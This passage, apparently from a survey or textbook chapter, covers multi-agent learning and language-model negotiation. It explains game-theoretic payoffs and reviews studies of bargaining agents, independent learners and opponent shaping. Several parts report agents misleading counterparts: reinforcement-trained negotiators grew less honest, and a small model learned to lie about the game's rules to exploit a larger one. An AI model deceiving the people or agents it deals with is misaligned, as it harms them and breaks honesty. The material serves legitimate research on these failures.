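Stastny and colleagues consider companies that train negotiating agents separately and release them without consulting each other. Each company's choice of agent is then a move in a larger game. In the concert example, suppose each company can release either an agent that insists on its owner's favourite concert or a flexible agent. If two flexible agents settle on each concert equally often, and we ignore the few rounds they need to agree, the companies face these payoffs.

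| | Column's agent insists on Stravinsky | Column's agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Row's agent insists on Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Row's agent is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which insisting is like going straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each developer chooses an insistent agent with probability 1/3, so their agents fail to agree one time in nine. A developer that visibly releases an insistent agent first can get its favourite outcome, as long as the other developer can still change its agent.

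The developers could avoid this by agreeing on a rule before release. Without such an agreement, the risk of failure gives each developer some reason to accept other rules besides its favourite. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use, since their method only chooses from a short list people wrote in advance. The method also assumes that each agent knows its partner's true rewards. Separate developers may not want to reveal these, because they can gain by misreporting them.

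### How much language models leave on the table

Language-model agents usually receive their payoffs in a prompt, without being told which bargaining rule to follow. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested five models with AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations over online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The buyer and seller must agree on price and other terms, such as delivery speed or lease length, without seeing each other's preferences.

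All payoffs are in money, so the price only divides the total gain between the buyer and the seller, while the other terms determine its size. For example, suppose free returns are worth $10 to the buyer and cost the seller $4. If they add free returns and raise the price by $7, each side gains $3.

Only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations, depending on the model, ran out of time without an agreement. But the average agreement achieved only 57% to 67% of the largest possible total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within five percentage points of the maximum most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4.

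Liu and colleagues also counted how many of these near-efficient agreements were balanced. They counted an agreement as balanced if the product of the two sides' shares of the maximum was at least 0.20, which at full efficiency means that neither side gets less than about 28%. At most 8.9% of any model's agreements were both near-efficient and balanced. The figure was 8.5% for Claude and 8.1% for GPT-5.4, so most of Claude's near-efficient agreements were unbalanced.

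These figures partly reflect which partners the agents chose. Of the 160 tasks, 120 have several buyers or sellers, and Liu and colleagues compare each agreement with the best that any pair could have reached. Two agents may therefore fall short of the maximum even if they negotiate the best possible contract with each other.

Language models did much better in a simpler setting. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer with private information about demand negotiated with a seller over a quantity and a total payment. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible gain, before accounting for delay. The contract had only two terms, and the prompts included the payoff formulas and the probabilities of different levels of demand, which probably explains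 much of the difference from AgenticPay.

Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's actions. Players in this equilibrium would take 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. If gains shrink with every round, the delay reduces them by 21% to 34% of the maximum, depending on how patient the agents are. But two programs can exchange offers in seconds, so an extra round may reduce the gains very little. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test.

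The most capable models were best at avoiding losses. The weakest group reached agreements that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Capability predicted less reliably which side got the larger share. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model got 27% of the gains when it sold to the strongest models from the other two companies.

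The patience stated in the prompts had the largest effect on the division and accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain. This fits Rubinstein's model, in which the more patient player gets more. But an AI agent's patience can be just a number in its instructions, and its owner can choose a number that doesn't match how much delay really matters to them. An owner who needs a quick deal could tell the agent to bargain as if delay didn't matter.

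### Information that doesn't help its holder

Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models often can't use knowledge of the other side's preferences to their advantage, though in theory an agent should be able to.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of a cheap product such as a bag of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both send a message and name a price. Once their prices are compatible, they trade at the midpoint between them. The researchers ran 320 negotiations for each of five models, varying whether each agent knew what the item was worth to the other. The Nash solution is always the price halfway between the item's value to the buyer and its value to the seller.

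When both agents knew both values, the average price differed from the Nash solution by at most 7% of the surplus, which is the buyer's value minus the seller's. When only one agent knew both values, the other agent did better. A buyer who didn't know the seller's value got between 58% and 70% of the surplus, and a seller who didn't know the buyer's value got between 62% and 68%. Theory predicts the opposite, because an informed seller can name a price just below what the item is worth to the buyer and refuse to change it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed agent instead made concessions towards the uninformed agent's ambitious opening price.

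The informed agents did try to exploit their position. They averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 on an honesty scale from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 2 is withholding information without misleading. The uninformed agents tended to believe them, scoring slightly above the midpoint of a similar credulity scale, but still got the better price. These ratings depend on a single judge, GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models tested.

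In every condition, at least 97.5% of the negotiations ended in a deal. This is consistent with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem because the ranges of possible values given in the prompts guaranteed that a trade was worthwhile.

The second study, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), gives agents more to trade. A buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, model, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both receive a ranked list of what matters to the other. The table shows results for the model Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per condition. A payoff of 0 is as bad as walking away, and 1 is the agent's ideal contract.

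| Who knows the other's preferences | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is about three times its standard error, while the seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain. Cosentino and colleagues examined the model's written reasoning and found that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers then used this knowledge to offer what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price.

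The final price mostly followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem by requiring each agent to state what it would give and what it wanted in return before every offer. This didn't make the agreements more efficient, and when both sides knew each other's preferences, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. Knowing each other's preferences did help the pair, reducing the average distance from the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053. So the agents used this knowledge to find better agreements, but not to get more for themselves.

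### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning can help an agent get a larger share of the gain, but this doesn't necessarily increase the total. When agents negotiate only over a price, the price divides the gain from a trade without changing its size. Training can then increase the total only by helping the agents complete more worthwhile trades.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, using its own share of the surplus as the reward, or zero if there was no deal. Training only the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus in negotiations where only the buyer knew both sides' values for the item. Training only the seller raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training algorithm, in negotiations where only the seller knew both values. With the 47% increase, the average price was higher than the item's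 value to the buyer, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The trained agents also became less honest, by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers, although the reward didn't depend on honesty.

Training one model to play both roles against itself led to an uneven split. Prices moved in the seller's favour, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. In one condition, the seller gained 15% of the surplus and the buyer lost 22%, so their combined payoff fell. Across conditions, the combined payoff fell by up to 14% of the surplus.

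In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) studied a harder problem, in which about a third of the items are worth less to the buyer than to the seller, so the agents should walk away from those trades. They first ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 got the largest share in both roles, 47% as buyer and 77% as seller, and had the highest deal rates. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the others, and then made large concessions. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and had the smallest share (24%) and the lowest deal rate (86%). Hard bargaining therefore didn't reduce the number of deals, although the prompts had advised every model to open aggressively.

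Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small models in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate negotiations between copies of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus in most conditions, but its effect on the total surplus varied.

- The smaller model had been a poor buyer. Against GPT-4.1, its share rose from 22% to 41% and its deal rate from 54% to 70%. Multiplying shares by deal rates suggests that GPT-4.1 got about 41% of the available gains both before and after, so the buyer's improvement came from extra trades.
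- The larger model had been closing 97% of worthwhile deals as a seller against GPT-4.1. After imitation it closed only 49%, which roughly halved the total gain. It probably ended up with less itself, because the larger share of each deal didn't make up for the deals it lost.

The second stage was reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99%, but its share fell back to 40%, almost exactly where it had started. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was based partly on the agent's share of the surplus. That part was zero whether the agent walked away or accepted a loss, so the agent had nothing to gain by refusing a bad deal. Before training, the smaller model as a seller agreed to a deal with GPT-4.1 in 4% of cases where no worthwhile trade existed. Imitation reduced this to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 4%.

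Reinforcement learning raised the agent's share in one study and lowered it in the other, although both rewarded a larger share. The opponents may explain the difference. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained each single-role agent against an untrained copy of the same small model, which would even pay more than an item was worth to it. Bergemann and colleagues used a stronger opponent, and their agents had already learned to hold out for prices that this opponent often rejected, so the easiest way to earn more reward was to accept less and close the deal.

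## What agents learn when each follows only its own reward

Bergemann and colleagues trained their negotiators against a partner that never changed. When several agents learn at once, the simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent tries to increase its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment. For small games, we can calculate the outcome of this process.

### Why the gradient points towards defection

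Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Averaging over the four cells gives agent 1 an expected payoff of

u₁ = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

Many training algorithms estimate the gradient, the rate at which expected reward changes as the policy changes, and then adjust the policy slightly in the direction that raises the reward. The slope of u₁ in p is −1 − q, which is negative for every q, so agent 1 lowers p at every step. By symmetry, agent 2 lowers q. The slope of the total payoff, u₁ + u₂, in p is 3 − 2q, which is always positive, so these steps reduce the agents' total payoff.

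Suppose both agents start by cooperating with probability 0.9, and at each step each agent changes its probability by 0.01 times the slope of its own expected payoff. In the first step, each lowers its probability by 0.019, which raises its own payoff by 0.036 and lowers the other's by 0.059. Both payoffs fall by about 0.023, although each agent's change would have raised its own payoff if the other had not changed. After 64 steps both always defect, and their average payoff has fallen from 2.89 to 1.

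One remedy is reward mixing, which adds the other agent's payoff, multiplied by a weight w, to each agent's reward. The slope becomes

−1 − q + w(4 − q),

so cooperation pays once w is greater than (1 + q)/(4 − q). The threshold is 1/4 against a partner that always defects and 2/3 against one that always cooperates. It is higher against a cooperator because defecting then gains the agent more (2 instead of 1) and costs the partner less (3 instead of 4). These thresholds match the ones from splitting the game into a shared and an opposed part. A weight of w shrinks the opposed part, relative to the shared part, to (1 − w)/(1 + w) of its original size, which is three fifths at w = 1/4 and one fifth at w = 2/3.

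A moderate weight can produce a very unequal result. At w = 1/2 the slope is 1 − 1.5q, which is positive when q is below 2/3 and negative when above. If one agent starts slightly less cooperative than the other, it ends up always defecting while the other always cooperates. Their original payoffs are then 5 and 0, which is a higher total than the 2 they would have earned without mixing.

In a repeated game, the partner's reactions also matter. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability a if agent 1 cooperated in the previous round and with probability b if it defected. By cooperating now, agent 1 loses 1 + q in this round but raises the chance that agent 2 cooperates in the next round by a − b. If agent 1 will itself cooperate with probability p in that round, this is worth γ(a − b)(4 − p), so cooperation pays if

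γ(a − b) > (1 + q)/(4 − p).

Playing with a responsive partner therefore has much the same effect as giving weight to the partner's payoff. Against tit-for-tat, a − b is 1, and two cooperating agents have a reason to continue if γ is above 2/3, as we found for repeated play. But agents that start with random policies don't respond to each other, so a − b is close to zero and both learn to defect. After that they rarely cooperate, so they get little experience of how a partner would respond to cooperation. This outcome isn't inevitable, since some pricing algorithms that learn independently end up keeping prices high.

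### Learning in an environment that keeps changing

Many reinforcement learning algorithms work reliably only if the environment stays the same. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate part of the way towards the reward r it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′:

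Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. With one agent and few enough states to list in a table, the estimates approach the correct values as long as the agent keeps trying every action. When a partner is also learning, the correct values are no longer fixed, because changes in the partner's policy change both the rewards and the next states. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

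An agent could instead track every combination of actions the group might take, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, reaching 100,000 for five agents with ten actions each. Du and colleagues note that independent learning avoids this growth but performs worse because it ignores how the other agents are changing.

In two-by-two games, we can follow the simultaneous changes exactly. The table gives the slope of agent 1's payoff in four games from earlier sections, where p and q are now the two agents' probabilities of choosing the action in brackets. The last column shows where gradient learners go if p and q both start close to one half.

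| Game | Slope of agent 1's payoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate) | −1 − q | both defect and get 1 |
| Stag hunt (stag) | 3q − 2 | both hunt hares and get 3 instead of 4 |
| Chicken (swerve) | 2 − 3q | one swerves and gets 2, the other gets 7 |
| Matching pennies (heads) | 4q − 2 | the agents circle around one half |

In the stag hunt, the agents learn the less risky equilibrium because neither starts out confident that the other will hunt the stag. If both started out more than 2/3 confident of this, they would learn to hunt the stag. In Chicken, a tiny initial difference decides who benefits. If agent 1 starts with a 51% chance of swerving and agent 2 with a 50% chance, agent 1 learns to always swerve and agent 2 learns to always go straight.

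In matching pennies, agent 1 wants the coins to match and agent 2 wants them to differ. The slope of agent 2's expected payoff with respect to its own probability of heads is 2 − 4p, where p is agent 1's probability of heads. When agent 2 shows heads more than half the time, agent 1 moves towards heads. Agent 2 then moves towards tails, agent 1 follows, and the cycle repeats. If the agents could adjust continuously, they would stay at the same distance from the equilibrium, but with separate steps they spiral away from it. At a step size of 0.025, their squared distance grows by 1% per step, so agents that start 0.1 from the equilibrium are 0.5 away after about 320 steps, or roughly five circuits. Doubling one agent's payoffs makes the agents' total payoff vary between outcomes, but they still circle, so cycling isn't confined to strictly zero-sum games.

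### What regret can and cannot guarantee

The long-run record of play can have predictable properties even when policies keep changing. A player's average regret is how much more it would have earned per round by playing the best single action every time, given what the others did. Simple learning rules can push this regret towards zero whatever the other players do.

If every player uses such a rule, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because if we treat the recorded frequencies as the recommendation device, a player's regret is the most it could gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

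In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this guarantee implies defection. A player earns at least 1 less in each round by cooperating than by defecting, so a player with regret below 0.01 cooperates less than 1% of the time.

Agents with low regret can earn less than agents with high regret. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate earn 3 each per round, yet each has a regret of 2 per round because the calculation assumes the partner would have kept cooperating with a defector. If both changed their strategies to remove this regret, they would end up earning 1 each.

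The guarantee allows a wider range of outcomes in Chicken, where the drivers' total payoff could settle anywhere from 7.2 to 10.5 per round. At 7.2, they crash in a fifth of all rounds.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000) that a more detailed kind of regret gives a stronger result. Each player looks back at the rounds in which it used its current action, calculates how much more it would have earned with each alternative, and switches to an alternative with a probability proportional to that gain. If every player does this, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

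No comparable guarantee exists for Nash equilibrium. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoff functions. Gradient learning is uncoupled, because agent 1 can calculate −1 − q from its own payoffs and agent 2's behaviour. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled process converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has only one. Some do converge in particular games, as gradient learning does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The result matters when AI agents come from different developers, who may not know each other's reward functions.

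Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows a way around the result. Uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can eventually reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. That equilibrium may still be bad for the players, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the search ends in mutual defection.

### From competition to cooperation in Pong

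Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks to choose actions, let researchers study these problems in video games. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (2017; preprint 2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained two agents to play Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to keep a ball from getting past. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from screen images.

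In ordinary Pong, the player who scores gets 1 and the other gets −1. Because the game is zero-sum, reward mixing, which adds w times the opponent's reward, would only multiply the agent's own reward by 1 − w. Tampuu and colleagues instead changed the reward for scoring, ρ, in steps from 1 down to −1, while the player who missed the ball always got −1. The rewards for each lost ball then split into a shared part, −(1 − ρ)/2, and an opposed part, (1 + ρ)/2, which is added for the scorer and subtracted for the other player. The game is purely competitive at ρ = 1, and the players' rewards are identical at ρ = −1.

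After 12.5 million training steps, the competitive agents could return fast balls and quickly put the ball back into play. The agents with identical rewards learned to pass the ball horizontally, and in some exchanges they could keep it in play indefinitely. Both of these cooperative agents moved to the top edge of the screen, where a random movement could push them in only one direction. They also learned to avoid serving, because the game offered no positive rewards. Agents did the same whenever ρ, the reward for scoring, was zero or negative.

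For every ρ between −1 and 0, both agents would do best by keeping the ball in play forever. But if they expect to lose it soon anyway, each would rather get ρ than −1. The number of wall bounces, which the researchers used as a sign of aggressive play, stayed high until ρ fell to zero and then tended to decline. Long rallies appeared abruptly at ρ = −0.75, where the opposed part is only a seventh of the shared part. (The article prints 0.75, but its description of the games fits only the negative value.) Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, an earlier article by members of the team, reported a smooth transition instead. Agents may therefore compete even when both would prefer to cooperate, if they aren't skilled enough to sustain cooperation.

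Training against another learner also had an advantage. An agent trained this way beat one trained against the game's built-in opponent by an average score of 21–2. The losing agent had learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in opponent, and it also lost on average to all four versions of a simple hand-written program. A changing partner makes learning less stable but exposes an agent to more situations. Du and colleagues describe a related argument that growing populations can help learning because other agents' changes force an agent to keep exploring.

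### Why greater capacity had opposite effects

The rewards in Pong were designed to make the agents more or less cooperative. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied two games in which the agents had to learn how to cooperate and how to defect. Each agent was again an independent deep Q-network.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each. Each can also fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice disappears for a set time. Firing earns nothing directly, but it can give the remaining agent time alone with the apples. In experiments, the agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. They became more aggressive when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed a rival for longer.

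In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, each wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and each gets a bonus if both are that close. The wolves learned to hunt together more often when the bonus was larger or that distance was longer. Some wolves found each other before hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues compared these games with the standard ones by running each game's more and less cooperative policies against each other and building payoff tables from the results. They distinguished greed, a reason to defect when exploiting a cooperator earns more reward than cooperating with it, from fear, a reason to defect when being exploited is worse than mutual defection. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas,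 stag hunts and games of Chicken, depending on its settings. Agents in Gathering have reason to defect out of fear because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

In *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), larger neural networks made agents more cooperative in Wolfpack and more aggressive in Gathering, where the effect held at every level of scarcity. In both games, the larger network was better at learning the behaviour that depended on the other agent. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while paying little attention to its rival, but it has to track the rival to hit it with a beam. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy to learn and coordinating with a partner is hard. These networks were tiny by later standards, and the experiment compared only two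 sizes, so it doesn't establish how more capable agents behave in general. It does show that we can't predict the effect of capability from a payoff table alone, since larger networks had opposite effects in two games with the same kind of table.

More patient agents, meaning those with a higher discount factor, defected more in both Gathering and Wolfpack, even though patience can sustain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because the benefit of attacking a rival comes only later. Suppose an agent collects half an apple per step when it shares. If it attacks, it collects nothing for 10 steps, then one apple per step for the 25 steps it has alone. The discounted gain from attacking is about twice the loss at γ = 0.99 but only half the loss at γ = 0.9. Patience helps cooperation when the partner will retaliate effectively,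 but it also makes an agent more willing to give up reward now to remove a competitor.

### Changing the incentives during training

Researchers have since tried to change what independent learners earn without taking over their decisions. Some methods let agents reward or penalise each other, but fixed amounts work only if they are large enough relative to the game's payoffs. One method requires a token worth at least 1 in our Prisoner's Dilemma. If all payoffs were ten times larger, the token would need to be worth at least 10.

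*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called DRIVE that adjusts automatically. When an agent's last step went at least as well as it expected, it reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward. The reporting agent adds the reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. With several neighbours, each agent uses only the lowest figure.

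Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator and only the defector sends a report. It reports 5, and the cooperator, which has been averaging 0, replies with −5. The defector's reward falls to 0 and the cooperator's rises to 5. If both agents keep cooperating or both keep defecting, the replies are zero and the rewards don't change. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 3 and defecting earns 0. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns 1. The gradient therefore points towards cooperation whatever the partner does. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten, or adding a constant to them, doesn't affect this comparison.

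Altmann and colleagues report that DRIVE also maintained cooperation in more complex social dilemmas when the rewards changed, while competing methods did not. They don't claim that learning always converges. DRIVE requires agents to follow the protocol honestly. In the example, a defector that sent no report would keep its payoff of 5, so an owner who cared only about that agent's original payoff would have a reason to disable the reports.

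Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, replace the agents' rewards altogether. They use Harvest, a game in which apples grow back faster near other apples, so agents that pick everything destroy their future supply. In earlier work on Harvest, agents typically first harvested inefficiently, then depleted the apples and fought, and finally learned to harvest more sustainably.

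In MARP, a program compares pairs of completed games using a measure of how the whole group did, such as total harvest, equality or the absence of conflict. A neural network learns from these comparisons to predict a reward for each step an agent takes, and the agents train on the predicted rewards. Each agent still sees only its own surroundings. If the agents in one game eat isolated apples too early and harvest less in total, the network should learn to assign a lower reward to eating an isolated apple, even though nobody wrote a rule about it.

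Caftory and colleagues report that MARP brought behaviour closer to the chosen social goals than ordinary rewards did. They tested it only in Harvest and call it a proof of concept. MARP also requires someone to control how all the agents learn. A company training its own agents could do this, but competing companies would first have to agree on a goal.

### Language models trained on their own payoffs

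Unlike these small networks, language models often start with cooperative habits from earlier training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether those habits persist when each agent learns only from its own payoff. They trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

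- The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) uses the payoff table from this section. The prompt calls the actions A and B and doesn't name the game, so that a model can't simply recall advice about it.
- In Split No-Comm, the agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to an agent, and both agents know all the values. They submit their demands at the same time. If the demands for an item exceed the supply, the agents share it in proportion to what they asked for.
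- In Trust-and-Split, the agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each sends one message before they submit their demands. They see each other's hands and demands after the round.

In the two splitting games, the agents do best jointly when each item goes to whoever values it more. In Trust-and-Split, an agent with the losing hand can gain 5 by demanding all the coins instead of none, because it then gets five coins worth 1 each, but its partner loses 50. An agent that weighted its partner's payoff at just over one tenth of its own would have no incentive to do this. If both agents always demand everything, each averages 27.5 per round, compared with 50 if they cooperate.

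The researchers trained the agents with a multi-agent version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training language models. They ran several copies of the same game with the same random events, such as which hands the agents received. For each turn, they calculated an agent's discounted reward from that point on and subtracted the average for the same agent in the other copies. Training then made the words the agent produced in that turn more likely if the result was positive and less likely if it was negative.

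For example, suppose an agent plays the same round of the Prisoner's Dilemma four times against a cooperator, earning 3 each of the three times it cooperates and 5 the one time it defects. Each choice is scored by its payoff minus the average of the other three. Defecting scores 5 − 3 = 2 and each cooperation scores 3 − 11/3 ≈ −0.67, so training makes defection more likely. This is a sample estimate of the negative slope from the start of the section. The model played against itself, but each side learned only from its own reward.

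All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the IPD, their average payoffs started above the level of mutual defection and then fell to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before returning to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started poorly and moved directly to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to demand as much as possible of every item, which earned them about 65% of the maximum. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

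The fixed length of the games doesn't seem to explain the greedy play. Defection is the only equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, but Piche and colleagues saw no difference when the number of rounds was random. The same Qwen model could also learn to cooperate in ten-round games when trained with Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that takes account of the partner's interests and learning.

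Agents also became cooperative again when the researchers kept GRPO but rewarded each agent with the sum of both payoffs. The table shows average payoffs per round when policies from the two kinds of training played each other in Trust-and-Split, with the row agent's payoff first.

| | Partner trained on the sum | Partner trained on its own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
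| Trained on its own payoff | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This table has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, although a greedy agent gains only 0.7 more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it. Fear of being exploited is a much stronger reason to defect, because an agent that cooperates with a greedy partner loses 10. Training agents on the total solves the dilemma only if every owner does it. An owner who expects others to train greedy agents would be better off doing the same.

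### A small model that learned to mislead a larger one

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI whose weights stayed fixed. In Trust-and-Split, averaged over three training runs, the small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more than its opponent, and the gap kept widening.

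The trained model sometimes lied about the rules. When it held scissors and its opponent held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, which would mean that it valued the coins more and its opponent should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In one example conversation, it used its written reasoning for arithmetic and didn't consider whether its partner might be lying. The same pattern appeared after about 150 steps against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, but the researchers ran this experiment only once.

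The agents trained against copies of themselves had reported their hands truthfully, probably because lying gains nothing when the other side demands all the coins regardless. Lying became profitable for the smaller model when its partner was a larger, cooperative model that adjusted its demands based on what it was told.

Both opponents used a low reasoning setting and couldn't learn from being cheated. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to exploit a model when trained specifically against it, but not how often ordinary partners would do so or whether more careful reasoning would prevent it.

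The evidence for a drift to greedy play is similarly limited. The experiments covered small models in two-player games, and the models were sensitive to the required answer format. More importantly, the training rewarded each agent only for its own score in a social dilemma. Developers also train models on human ratings, examples of good conversations, and tasks such as programming, where there may be no other player to exploit. The results don't show that these other kinds of training make models greedy, or that reinforcement learning does so regardless of what it rewards.

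*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* gives further evidence that the details of the reward matter.

In a 2026 article, models trained with reinforcement learning played games such as Avalon, in which players with hidden roles talk and vote. The models became particularly good at inferring other players' roles from the discussion and predicting their decisions. In separate tests on steering votes and winning approval for a team, they learned to change other players' decisions when the reward explicitly measured that effect.

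## Learning that takes the other learner into account

Independent learners treat each other's policies as fixed. But if a partner is also learning, its future behaviour depends on what it experiences now. An agent can take this into account without giving any weight to the partner's payoff. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when both sides can gain.

### Looking one learning step ahead

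Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method of this kind, known as LOLA. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected total reward, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, meaning the numbers that training adjusts. A plain learner follows the gradient of V₁ as if θ₂ would stay the same. A LOLA agent tries to increase its reward after agent 2's next learning step:

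V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and Δθ₂ is the step that agent 2 would take if it were a plain learner with step size η. This step depends on θ₁, so agent 1 can influence it. If the step is small, agent 1 updates its parameters in the direction

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in agent 2's policy affects agent 1's reward, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns.

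In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, if agent 1 cooperates with probability p, the second term is −η(4 − p), so agent 1 moves towards defection even faster. Agent 1 can't reward agent 2 for cooperating, because its choice can't depend on what agent 2 did.

The result changes when the game is repeated, because cooperating can raise an agent's payoff if its partner responds strongly enough to cooperation. Suppose again that agent 1 cooperates with probability a after agent 2 cooperated and b after it defected, while agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round, and that both try to maximize their average payoff. Agent 1 can make cooperation more attractive to agent 2 by raising a and lowering b. If a, b and q all start at one half, a plain learner lowers both a and b, because its payoff has a slope of −0.75 in each. The LOLA term changes the slopes to −0.75 + 10.5η for a and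 −0.75 − 14η for b. At η = 0.1, these are 0.3 and −2.15, so agent 1 raises a and lowers b. This path ends at tit-for-tat (a = 1, b = 0), against which agent 2 learns to cooperate.

Foerster and colleagues found this pattern in experiments. Two plain learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned to defect, while two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat. LOLA also had the highest average payoff in a tournament between learning algorithms. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents converged to the equilibrium, while plain learners circle around it. LOLA's extra term may explain why. In the single-round game, the term for agent 1 is −16η(p − ½), where p is its probability of showing heads, so the term pulls p back towards one half.

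### What LOLA needs to know

LOLA is impractical for large models because, as Piche and colleagues point out, the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. The term ∇₁∇₂V₂ has an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each agent, so for two language models with 7 billion parameters each, it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

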